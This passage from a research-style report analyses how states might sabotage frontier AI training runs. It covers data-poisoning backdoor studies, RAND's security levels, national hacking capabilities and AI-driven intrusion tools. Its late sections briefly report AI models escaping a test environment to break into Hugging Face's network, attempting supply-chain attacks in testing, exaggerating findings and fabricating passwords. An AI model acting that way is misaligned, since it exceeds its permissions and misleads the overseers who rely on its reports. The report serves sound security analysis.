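before someone finds it. With a test every five days, that is 7.5 days if $q$ is 50 per cent, but 47.5 days if $q$ is 10 per cent. The formula is a little optimistic, because it treats each test as a fresh chance, and a test that missed a flaw once may well miss it again. Developers can bring the delay down by testing more often or by testing for more kinds of failure. Neither helps much if $q$ is close to zero, which is the case when the model misbehaves only in circumstances that no test includes.

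### The ByteDance intern

The best-known deliberate sabotage of AI training came from inside a company. In August 2024 ByteDance dismissed an intern who, according to its statement (translated by Futurism), had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project. The company said that its commercial products and large models were unaffected. It called rumours of 8,000 affected chips and tens of millions of dollars in losses "seriously exaggerated" (Fortune, 2024).

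ByteDance then sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. Shine's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* cites an internal memo that dated the interference to June and July 2024 and attributed it to his unhappiness with how resources were allocated.

Two years later, the people involved still disagree about how much he did. *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), compares their accounts. In an October 2026 podcast, the former intern admitted stopping another intern's programs about five times over roughly ten days, but denied wanting the computing power for himself. A document compiled by former colleagues, three of whom put their names to it, describes four months of disruption. The disruption allegedly began with a small project on at most 100 chips and moved on to Goku, a video model that was a much higher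 priority for ByteDance. A court ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan, but ByteDance has appealed.

If the colleagues are right, most of the damage came from the search for a cause. The faults came and went, so when a run recovered after a change, the team couldn't be sure the change had fixed it. They suspected the hardware, the data, the settings and the code, and checking each one took more runs and more waiting. The search ended on 30 July, when someone noticed altered code on one machine by chance. The colleagues also say the intern had been attending the meetings about the faults. He denies affecting the research of anyone except the person he was targeting.

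A foreign intelligence service would lack much of what made this possible, because the intern already had access to the machines and understood the project, but it would have more people and more patience. The case also involved research projects, which tend to have looser controls than a company's main training run. It suggests that a team of capable engineers can spend weeks or months mistaking sabotage for bad luck, at least when they have no reason to suspect it.

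### Delay and the lead between rivals

Whether these delays would matter to a rival depends on how far apart the two sides are. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. In early 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023. Both estimates are rough because they compare test scores of released models and leave out any that companies keep private.

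| Effect on a 90-day run | Delay | Share of a 3-month lead | Share of a 7-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forced stop a day, hourly checkpoints | 8 days | 9% | 4% |
| Two weeks offline to remove an intruder | 14 days | 15% | 7% |
| One of four equal sites lost halfway through | 15 days | 16% | 7% |
| Corruption from day 20, found on day 60 | 40 days | 44% | 19% |
| Only site out of action for six months | 183 days | 200% | 86% |

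Only the last of these would let a rival three months behind overtake the developer, and it requires that the developer have a single site and be unable to move the run elsewhere. The 40-day loss is about as long as the delay of at least six weeks that Anthropic attributed to its own safety and security work in late 2026, and nobody thinks that delay decided the race.

But if two developers were only a month apart, and the first to automate its research could then extend its lead, a 40-day delay would be enough to change the winner. The attacker would still have to pick the right run in time.

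### Flaws that survive into the finished model

Undetected corruption would not delay a training run, but it could help an attacker more than a delay of a few weeks, which still leaves the developer with a working model. A model with a hidden flaw might fail during a crisis, when its owner most needs it. The flaw might also pass to later models, since developers use existing models to produce training data and write code for the next ones, though it is uncertain whether the flaw would survive that process.

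The best evidence on how such a flaw could get in comes from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants misleading material in a model's training data. The usual aim is a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until the model meets a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, in which case the enormous datasets of frontier models would protect them from poisoning.

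Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model received 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents alongside its ordinary data. These documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish in response to a trigger.

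One hundred poisoned documents were not enough to do this reliably, but 250 were enough at every model size. The largest models had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and poisoned documents made up 0.00016 per cent of their training data. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data.

The researchers found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, a later stage of training, in two existing models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trigger made the models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. Without the trigger, the Llama model behaved almost normally and did about as well on standard tests as an unpoisoned one.

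These results fall well short of showing that an attacker could sabotage a frontier model. The largest model the team trained from scratch was about 150 times smaller than the 2-trillion-parameter model in Meta's reliability study. Making a model produce gibberish is also easy and of little use to a government. Anthropic says in its summary that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and that earlier work found backdoors in code and safety rules harder to create.

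Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training would survive the later phases of a realistic training run. When they trained some models further on clean data, a different backdoor that made the model switch from English to German slowly weakened. Previous studies don't settle the question. One suggested that backdoors that make a model produce gibberish survive later training, but its largest model had only 7 billion parameters. Another found that larger models were more likely to keep their backdoors, but those backdoors had not been planted in pre-training.

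Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender. The attacker has to choose the documents in advance, while the developer can later inspect the data and the finished model using whatever methods exist by then. Anthropic thinks the attacker's main difficulty is getting particular documents into the dataset at all, more than the number needed. However, the developer has to search an enormous dataset for a trigger it doesn't know.

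The attacker also doesn't know how the developer will filter the data or how later training will affect the backdoor, so it can't tell whether the backdoor has survived until it tries the trigger on the finished model. If the model is public, it can do that from an ordinary account, though the developer might notice. A rival state would most want to spoil the models that a developer keeps for its own research or for its government's use, but it may not be able to test those at all.

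## Which states could breach a leading AI developer today?

A state that wants to delete a developer's checkpoints or corrupt a training run from abroad has to get into the developer's network, or into the network of someone the developer depends on. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) provides the usual scale for judging whether a state could do this. It sorts attackers into five classes and defences into five matching levels, and draws on interviews with 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at AI companies. RAND designed the scale to address theft of model weights, so it only partly fits sabotage.

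### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

RAND groups attackers into five classes called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), each described by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each class has a matching security level (SL1 to SL5), which is the defence that would probably defeat such an operation.

| Attacker | People | Time | Budget, up to | Who can do this | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
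| OC1 | One, with limited skill | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyists | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable hacker | Weeks | $10,000 | Individual professionals | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten professionals, or an insider | Months | $1 million | Criminal syndicates, disgruntled staff | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists | A year | $10 million | Leading states, as routine work | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, for top priorities | SL5 |

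The people in an OC5 operation have "experience and expertise years ahead of the (public) state of the art" and use access that their state has built up over decades. Even the strongest states run only a handful of these operations. RAND therefore defines SL5 cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to defeat most of them.

A country can't be assigned a single level on RAND's scale of operational capacity (OC), because the same intelligence service runs both cheap and expensive operations. An OC4 operation has a budget of up to $10 million, which is very little compared with the billions that a frontier model costs. By RAND's definition, the top states can each mount more than 100 of these operations a year. A developer that has reached only SL3, which is meant to stop attacks up to OC3, therefore can't assume that a hostile state would save its hackers for other targets.

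RAND then listed 38 ways of getting closer to a model's weights, which it calls attack vectors. They range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery and a military takeover of the building. Experts scored the feasibility of each one from 1 (low) to 5 (high) for each class of attacker. Eight got a 1 for OC1, OC2 and OC3 but a higher score for OC4 or OC5. A company needs defences against these eight if it fears states, but can ignore them if it fears only criminals.

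The scores are easy to misread. RAND assumed that the victim was an average technology company with SL1 defences, so a 5 does not mean that a frontier developer would fall to the same attack. A success also means only a useful step towards the weights. And each score covers a single operation. If one operation has a 20 per cent chance of success and a state makes five independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is

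$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%$$

The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and the weaker attackers, but disagreed much more about human agents, suppliers, physical intrusion and what the strongest states can do. RAND thinks its estimates for those states may be too low, because national security experts told it that the vast majority of the state operations they knew of had never become public.

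### Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

The best public evidence of a state preparing to disrupt American systems concerns China. In May 2023 Microsoft described a Chinese group it called Volt Typhoon. In February 2024 CISA, the NSA and the FBI reported that the group had entered the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies concluded that it was preparing to disrupt these systems in a crisis or war, partly because the targets had little value for ordinary spying.

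China denies responsibility for the intrusions. In April 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported one side's account of a private meeting in Geneva at which Chinese officials had come close to admitting it. By that account, the Americans understood the officials to be linking the intrusions to US support for Taiwan.

The agencies named no AI developer among Volt Typhoon's victims, and many utilities are easier targets than a frontier developer. But data centres need electricity and water, so a state with access to utilities may be able to stop a training run without entering the developer's network.

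Salt Typhoon, another Chinese group, spied on telephone and internet companies. The White House said in December 2024 that the group had breached at least nine in the United States, and some of the intrusions reached the systems that carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In August 2025 agencies from 13 countries published a joint advisory that tied the activity to Chinese companies working for the country's army and intelligence services. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority* reports that the breach was so severe that American officials recommended encrypted messaging to the public, and that Chinese hackers had also recently breached Microsoft and the State Department.

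Salt Typhoon matters to an AI developer mainly because an attacker inside the telephone network can monitor the people it wants to deceive. RAND lists the ability to intercept communications among the resources that distinguish OC4 and OC5.

Routine Chinese operations also fail fairly often. Anthropic's *Disrupting AI espionage* reports that a group the company confidently linked to the Chinese state tried to enter about thirty organisations in 2025, including large technology companies, and succeeded in only a few cases.

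### The other capable states

The United States is almost certainly at OC5, the top of the scale. RAND cites press reports that American spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011 and that the Defense Department set aside at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020. Stuxnet, in which the United States probably took part, is one of the few operations that outsiders can study closely enough to rate as OC5.

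Russia showed comparable skill in the SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019. SolarWinds makes software that companies use to manage their networks. 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, an interview with the lead author of the RAND study, describes the attack. A group that experts believe works for Russian foreign intelligence altered the company's product while it was being built, so the source code still looked right to SolarWinds' engineers. About 18,000 organisations installed the altered version. The intruders targeted more than 200 of them, including Microsoft and several American government departments, and had about 14 months of access before anyone noticed.

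The SolarWinds hack was espionage, as far as anyone knows. But an AI developer also assembles its training software from many parts, and a state that can alter such software without changing the visible code has one of the skills needed for an integrity attack. It would still not know what change would spoil the model.

Strong states also use simple methods when these are enough. Microsoft disclosed in January 2024 that the same Russian group had read some of its executives' email after guessing the password of an old test account. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended the RAND framework from weights to research secrets and found several methods that experts considered feasible even for amateurs, such as using exposed passwords, misconfigured systems or former employees. A foreign intelligence service can therefore get in through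 a forgotten account even if the developer has spent heavily on defending against more sophisticated attacks.

Israel and the United Kingdom have smaller intelligence services, but both have breached well-protected targets. By most accounts, Israel helped build Stuxnet. In 2024 it blew up thousands of pagers that it had sold to Hezbollah through front companies. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that Britain's signals intelligence agency had hacked the Belgian telephone company Belgacom. Either country could probably breach a developer at SL3, but neither has any known reason to sabotage an American one.

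Iran and North Korea have a weaker record against well-defended targets. In 2012 hackers whom American officials linked to Iran wiped about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco. In late 2023 an Iranian group took over control equipment at American water utilities, some of which still used the manufacturer's default password.

North Korea may be the more dangerous of the two for an AI developer. The FBI blames it for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. The thieves got in through a supplier's software. American prosecutors have also charged North Koreans with getting remote jobs at US technology companies under false names. RAND puts insiders in the same class as criminal syndicates (OC3) because employees already have access that outsiders would need to gain. But North Korea mostly wants money, and it has no frontier AI developer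 that would benefit from delaying a competitor.

### How far to trust a ranking

Two well-known assessments try to compare countries directly. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research institute, put 15 countries into three tiers in 2021. Harvard's Belfer Center ranked 30 countries in its 2022 National Cyber Power Index.

| Country | International Institute for Strategic Studies, 2021 | Belfer Center, 2022 |
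|---|---|---|
| United States | First tier | 1st |
| China | Second tier | 2nd |
| Russia | Second tier | 3rd |
| United Kingdom | Second tier | 4th |
| Israel | Second tier | Outside the top ten |
| Iran | Third tier | 10th |
| North Korea | Third tier | Outside the top ten |

Belfer's index ranked Vietnam eighth, well above Israel. Few people who study offensive hacking would accept that order. The index combines many kinds of power, including domestic surveillance, defence and influence over technical standards, and it relies on public information, so a small country with excellent, secretive hackers will score badly. Both rankings also predate most of what the public now knows about Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon.

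The number of hackers a state has isn't a much better guide. RAND cites a remark by a former FBI director as implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers, but he was comparing them with the FBI's cyber staff, and the figure doesn't show how many could breach a well-defended target. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* suggests that headcounts are becoming less informative as AI tools improve.

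The operations are better evidence, and they support placing the United States, China and Russia at OC5, and Israel and the United Kingdom at OC4 or higher, probably reaching OC5 for a few top priorities. Iran and North Korea seem to fall between OC3 and OC4. The order within each group is mostly guesswork, and it matters less than whether a state can reach OC4, which may be enough to breach today's leading developers.

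### Where Anthropic and OpenAI stand

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security assessments put Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below SL3. Reuters said in a report carried by Daily Sabah that it could not verify the account. One retelling, ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), also puts the companies "at or slightly below" level three, but another, Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), puts both below it.

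The rating is plausible but not well established, because it is based on claims by two unnamed people. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay in the newsletter Attack Surface AI, also puts the leading companies at roughly SL3.

The security standard Anthropic adopted for its strongest models in May 2025 expressly excluded state programmes that target the company specifically. According to ProtoThema, Anthropic told the *Financial Times* that countering advanced state-backed threats needs more investment and cooperation with the government. OpenAI said that it uses several layers of protection, including AI tools. Neither company claimed in its answer that it could keep out a determined state.

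The known breaches are less serious than the rating might suggest. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and learned details of its technology. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day of its limited release, through access the company had given a contractor. Using a model takes far less access than changing a training run. But both cases involved systems or people at the edge of the company, where a patient state would probably start too.

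RAND's benchmarks give a rough sense of how much higher levels would help. They call for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker has a chance $f$ of getting through each of $n$ layers, and a chance $c$ of finding a flaw that defeats all of them at once, it gets in with probability

$$c + (1-c)\,f^{\,n}$$

If $f$ is 50 per cent and the layers are fully independent ($c = 0$), the attacker's chance is 25 per cent against two layers, 6 per cent against four and 0.4 per cent against eight. If $c$ is 5 per cent, the chances are 29, 11 and 5 per cent. Going from four layers to eight still roughly halves the risk, but adding more after that hardly helps. The developer then has to look for whatever the layers have in common, such as one supplier or one administrator with access to everything. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about the most capable attackers.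 Some thought the SL3 benchmark would stop anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

### What SL5 would demand

In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". A non-profit group of security engineers and strategists has since published a first draft of what it would take, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), drawing on advice from the security chiefs of AI companies and former government officials. The group wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to. Much of the draft deals with buildings and hardware, because those take years to change.

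The draft requires training and research to take place on a network with no outside connection. Systems that handle the most sensitive weights sit inside a further enclosure, the weight enclave, which runs only code the developer has tested and signed. Each enclave must fit in a single facility. People without the highest level of vetting cannot enter the most sensitive areas alone, and even vetted staff work there in pairs. Private companies may be unable to vet people well enough without government help, and today's AI chips lack some of the protections the draft requires.

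A physical limit on how much data can leave an enclave is one of the main defences against theft. Consider a model with a trillion parameters, which takes up two terabytes. If the limit were one megabit per second, an invented figure, copying the weights out would take

$$\frac{2 \times 10^{12} \times 8 \text{ bits}}{10^6 \text{ bits per second}} = 1.6 \times 10^7 \text{ seconds} \approx 185 \text{ days}$$

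A thief would have to stay hidden for six months to steal the weights. But a gradient has one entry per parameter, so a single exchange of gradients between two enclaves would also take six months at the same precision, and ordinary training exchanges them at every step. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this may make it infeasible to spread training over distant sites, but they speculate that some reinforcement learning might work with one exchange a day.

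Research would slow down too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that protecting research secrets at the two highest levels would reshape how a company works. At level 4, staff could work remotely only from approved places, would face strict rules on foreign travel and could not use AI coding assistants that run on outside servers. These rules would also hinder an integrity attack by protecting the knowledge it requires, which is spread across code, messages and people's memories and is harder to guard than a file of weights.

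Nobody has published a good estimate of the total time lost to security measures. For example, a researcher who tests a new idea every four days, then waits a fifth day for a security review, gets through 20 per cent fewer ideas. Over a year that is like losing ten weeks, longer than the delay from most of the attacks considered in the previous section. A developer that worried only about lost time might sensibly accept the risk of an attack. The case for SL5 rests more on preventing theft and hidden flaws in models that people will later rely on.

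RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic about the narrower problem of securing models that run after training. It proposes SL5 buildings with data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction, and argues that developers could build these facilities today with proven technology. The buildings would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. A training team that changes its code every day could not work with fixed software, though a hospital or a ministry perhaps could.

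### Defences against sabotage

The 2024 scale covers only the theft or copying of weights. RAND says that a model's integrity (nobody has altered it) and availability (it works when its owner needs it) also matter, but its study covers neither. The study also leaves out data poisoning, because it is of little use to someone stealing weights.

Much of the scale still applies to sabotage, since thieves and saboteurs use many of the same ways in. But a thief has to get terabytes of data out past the developer's defenses, while a saboteur may not need to take anything out. Limiting outgoing data, for example, doesn't stop someone from deleting checkpoints. A developer rated SL3 against theft could therefore be weaker than SL3 against sabotage, and the reported ratings of Anthropic and OpenAI don't establish whether this is true of either company.

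Some measures against theft also help against sabotage, while others leave a developer more vulnerable to it. Signed code and a rule that two people must approve important changes help against both. Keeping the weights in one building makes them easier to guard, but it goes against RAND's separate advice to disperse data centres. A developer also needs backup copies of its checkpoints that an intruder can't reach, yet RAND lists additional, less secure copies among the ways that weights get stolen. RAND's SL5 benchmark explicitly puts security ahead of availability, for instance by forbidding engineers to connect outside equipment to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault.

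To protect availability, a developer would also need spare power and cooling, and regular rehearsals of restarting from its backups. Some of this lies outside its control. A company could reach SL5 in its own buildings and still depend on an electricity supplier with SL2 defences, and Volt Typhoon shows that at least one state has looked for such suppliers.

To protect integrity, a developer needs to verify that its data, code and arithmetic haven't been altered. It can record who changed what, rebuild its software independently and repeat sample calculations on separate machines. Data is the hardest to verify, and an air gap doesn't help because the developer carries the data across it. Thiergart and colleagues include integrity and availability among their aims, and they require developers to isolate outside data until automated tools and human reviewers have screened it. But they concede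 that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers, and that solving the problem will take research breakthroughs.

### Chinese developers and American hackers

Much less is publicly known about the defences of Chinese developers. No assessment comparable to the one in the *Financial Times* has been published for DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot, and the few known incidents involve basic mistakes. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million log entries that included users' chats and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it quickly after Wiz reported it. The ByteDance intern's sabotage went unexplained for weeks. Neither case shows how well these companies protect their most important training runs today.

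Several leading Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, so they may have spent less on the isolation that American developers are building to prevent theft, though they still need to protect unfinished training runs. Chinese companies do have some protection that American ones lack. Press reports in 2025 described restrictions on foreign travel by DeepSeek staff and official advice to Chinese AI leaders to avoid visiting the United States, which would make it harder for foreign intelligence services to recruit them.

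The United States has more than enough skill to try. The Snowden documents showed that the NSA had broken into Huawei's servers, and Chinese authorities have accused the agency of many later operations. In 2022 they said it had hacked Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security said the NSA had used 42 hacking tools against the centre that keeps China's official time. Outsiders can't verify these accusations, and China has an interest in making them, but the alleged targets are the kind an agency like the NSA would choose.

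DeepSeek reported large-scale attacks on its public service in January 2025, and Chinese state media said they came from American internet addresses. Such addresses don't identify the attacker, and flooding a public service with traffic doesn't affect training. There is no public evidence that the US government has broken into a Chinese AI developer.

American intelligence services might also reach Chinese developers through American suppliers. Many Chinese developers have trained on Nvidia chips and the software that comes with them, and in July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in one of its chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contain any backdoor. As Chinese developers switch to domestic chips, American services lose whatever advantage they had from knowing the equipment. But the new chips and software also have undiscovered flaws, and others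 may find them before Chinese engineers do.

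## How does AI itself change the balance between attackers and defenders?

Breaking into a well-defended network has always taken skilled people, and even the largest intelligence services have too few of them. AI models can now do part of that work. They can also search a developer's own software for weaknesses, so they help both a state attacking a training run and the company protecting it.

### Tests of hacking ability

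The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, rates hacking tasks by how long a human expert would need to complete them. It estimates the longest tasks that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time within a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. At the newer rate, the length would grow almost sixfold in a year, compared with nearly threefold at the earlier one.

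Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend implied. AISI was unsure whether they marked a new, faster trend. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the research firm Lyptus, which worked with ten professional security experts, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. AISI and Lyptus measured different things, but both found rapid growth.

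An intrusion requires many tasks in succession. A model that completes each of ten tasks 80 per cent of the time would complete all ten only about 11 per cent of the time if one failure ended the attempt. AISI therefore also tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole intrusion.

One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and a newer version in 6 of 10 in May, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With only ten attempts each, the difference could be luck. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still get at least six of the nine successes about 18 per cent of the time. But the newer version also completed a simulated attack on industrial control systems, the kind of computers that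 run power and cooling plants, which no earlier model had done.

AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Its makers spent five months on it, gave it much stronger security and did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that both OpenAI models had solved it without human help. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, although AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

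Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. RAND's second-lowest class of attacker, a single professional with a budget of $10,000, could afford about 60 runs at that price.

The test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the network's protections, and the machines lacked recent security updates. A mistake in the setup also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network had automated protection but no security staff to notice an intruder and respond. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, said the result did not show that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.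 But AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). More money, better tools or a human guide could improve on it.

The lack of security staff matters a great deal for attacks on training, because an intruder who wants to delete checkpoints may need only a few hours, while one who wants to corrupt a run may have to stay unnoticed for weeks. When the security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on avoiding detection, it scored 52 per cent, against 51 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. On this evidence, models are improving much faster at breaking in than at staying hidden, which helps an attacker who wants to stop a run more than one who wants to corrupt it.

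### OpenAI's Critical rating

OpenAI rates its own models for dangerous abilities. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra met this standard. The model became the company's first at the Critical level (Gooding, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*).

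The rating seems to conflict with Irregular's result, but "hardened" has no agreed meaning, and a widely used browser is a different target from a guarded company network. OpenAI also has to judge what a model might do if someone put more effort into using it than any test has.

OpenAI says Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of forbidden hacking requests in tests designed to trick it, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These refusals hinder criminals more than they hinder a major state, which can use a model that its own companies built or one that anyone can download.

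In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's models escaped the test environment and broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) treats this as the point at which AI carried out an entire real-world intrusion by itself. Booz Allen sells cyber services to the US government and has an interest in alarming it, but the intrusion did happen.

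### How states use AI for hacking

In November 2025 Anthropic described a campaign in which a Chinese state group it calls GTG-1002 tried to break into about thirty organisations and succeeded in only a few cases. The company estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people made a handful of decisions in each intrusion. Claude also exaggerated its findings, and some of the passwords it claimed to have obtained did not work. Its human operators had to check the results, which limited how much time they saved.

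Ten months later, Anthropic's next major report covered a wider range of attackers. The Russian-aligned group that stole drone technology hit more than 20 government and defence organisations in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and used AI to rewrite its malware whenever security products recognised it. Separately, two Chinese undergraduates used Claude to find more than a dozen possible zero-days (flaws that a product's maker doesn't yet know about) in one month. CyberScoop quotes Anthropic's conclusion that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind an operation. If so, a developer that finds a skilled intruder can no longer assume that the intruder works for a government.

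The Russian-aligned group's speed in taking apart the stolen drone software matters for AI training too. A developer's code changes constantly, which makes it hard for a saboteur to understand, but an intruder with a good AI model could read it, along with the staff's messages, far faster than a team of analysts could. The intruder would still find it difficult to predict how a change would affect the finished model.

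In July 2026 a group of up to eight AI agents spent four days inside Taiwanese government systems, according to findings by the Israeli security firm Dream that Lee (2026) relays in *Dark models*. The agents compromised at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records, then turned towards the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an intrusion by AI agents but did not blame anyone or report any disruption. Lee also reports that another firm, TeamT5, saw Chinese state-affiliated groups more than double their volume of attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open models.

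### The breaches of American agencies

On 4 December 2026 *The New York Times* reported that China-linked hackers were probably behind recent breaches of US government systems, including sensitive networks used by the FBI and CIA. The attackers used Artex, a program that lets AI models run the stages of an intrusion. A Chinese engineer released it in the summer of 2026 for authorised security testing, and hackers then adopted it.

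CISA had issued an alert about such tools on 30 November. It said it had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, local governments and infrastructure operators, but did not say how many or name the agencies. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports CISA's view that the tools increase the speed of attacks and the number of organisations they reach, but do not change the attackers' methods or the flaws they exploit.

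According to Hindustan Times, it is not yet clear how serious the breaches were, or whether the hackers were doing anything different from the opportunistic probing seen in the past. Artex typically tries known flaws that the victim hasn't fixed, so a successful breach is as much a sign of poor maintenance as of a powerful attacker. But officials and experts thought it unusual for so many breaches to succeed in different places at once. President Trump played down the breaches, saying that the United States spies on China too.

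The FBI said that some intrusions using Artex had gone from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours, and that small groups could now run several campaigns at once, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that one Chinese group breached about 140 targets in 11 days, or about 13 a day, according to the security company CrowdStrike.

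All of these operations were for spying, theft or profit, and no public report connects any of them with the sabotage of a training run. But the evidence only includes operations that were detected. Artex creates a lot of suspicious traffic, and Anthropic can only see attackers who use Claude. A capable state that patiently ran its own model against one target would not appear in this evidence.

### AI and encryption

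On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged the operators of America's most sensitive networks to move immediately to stronger encryption. AI companies had privately told the government about discoveries that weaken some systems now in use. The NSA named neither the companies nor the affected methods (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*).

Two days earlier, Anthropic had announced that unreleased Claude models had found a new theoretical attack on two next-generation encryption standards. Independent cryptographers said the attack would need far more computing power than existing attacks that are already impractical. But a US official said the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

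In a calmer joint statement with CISA and the White House's cyber office, the NSA also said that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The two statements are compatible. An early warning makes sense even if nobody can break the encryption yet, because replacing encryption takes years, some of it is built permanently into equipment, and the NSA says that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later.

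For an AI developer, forged digital signatures would be a bigger problem than stored messages, since research secrets from 2026 may be worth little by the time a rival can read them. Developers use signatures to check that the software on their machines is the version their engineers approved, and the draft standard for SL5 relies on signed code. An attacker who could forge signatures could sabotage training with altered software that passes the check. Nothing in the public statements suggests that anyone can do this today.

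The disclosures also show how an AI lead can benefit a government. The NSA protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones, and it learned of these weaknesses before other countries did. It could in principle exploit them abroad while American operators repair them at home, and a rival government would have to assume that it might.

### Why more effort can help either side

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) shows that in simple models of invasions and cyberattacks, growing investment by both sides favours the attacker at first and the defender later. In an invasion, for example, an army with few soldiers leaves gaps in its border. If both armies grow a little, the attacker can send more troops through the gaps, but once the defender has enough soldiers to cover the whole border, further growth on both sides helps the defender.

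Software has a similar pattern. Suppose that each side finds any given flaw with probability $p$, that they search independently, and that the defender repairs whatever it finds at once. The attacker can use a flaw only if it has found it and the defender has not, which happens with probability

$$p\,(1-p)$$

This is small when both sides search badly, largest when $p$ is 50 per cent, and small again when both search well. AI raises $p$ for both sides.

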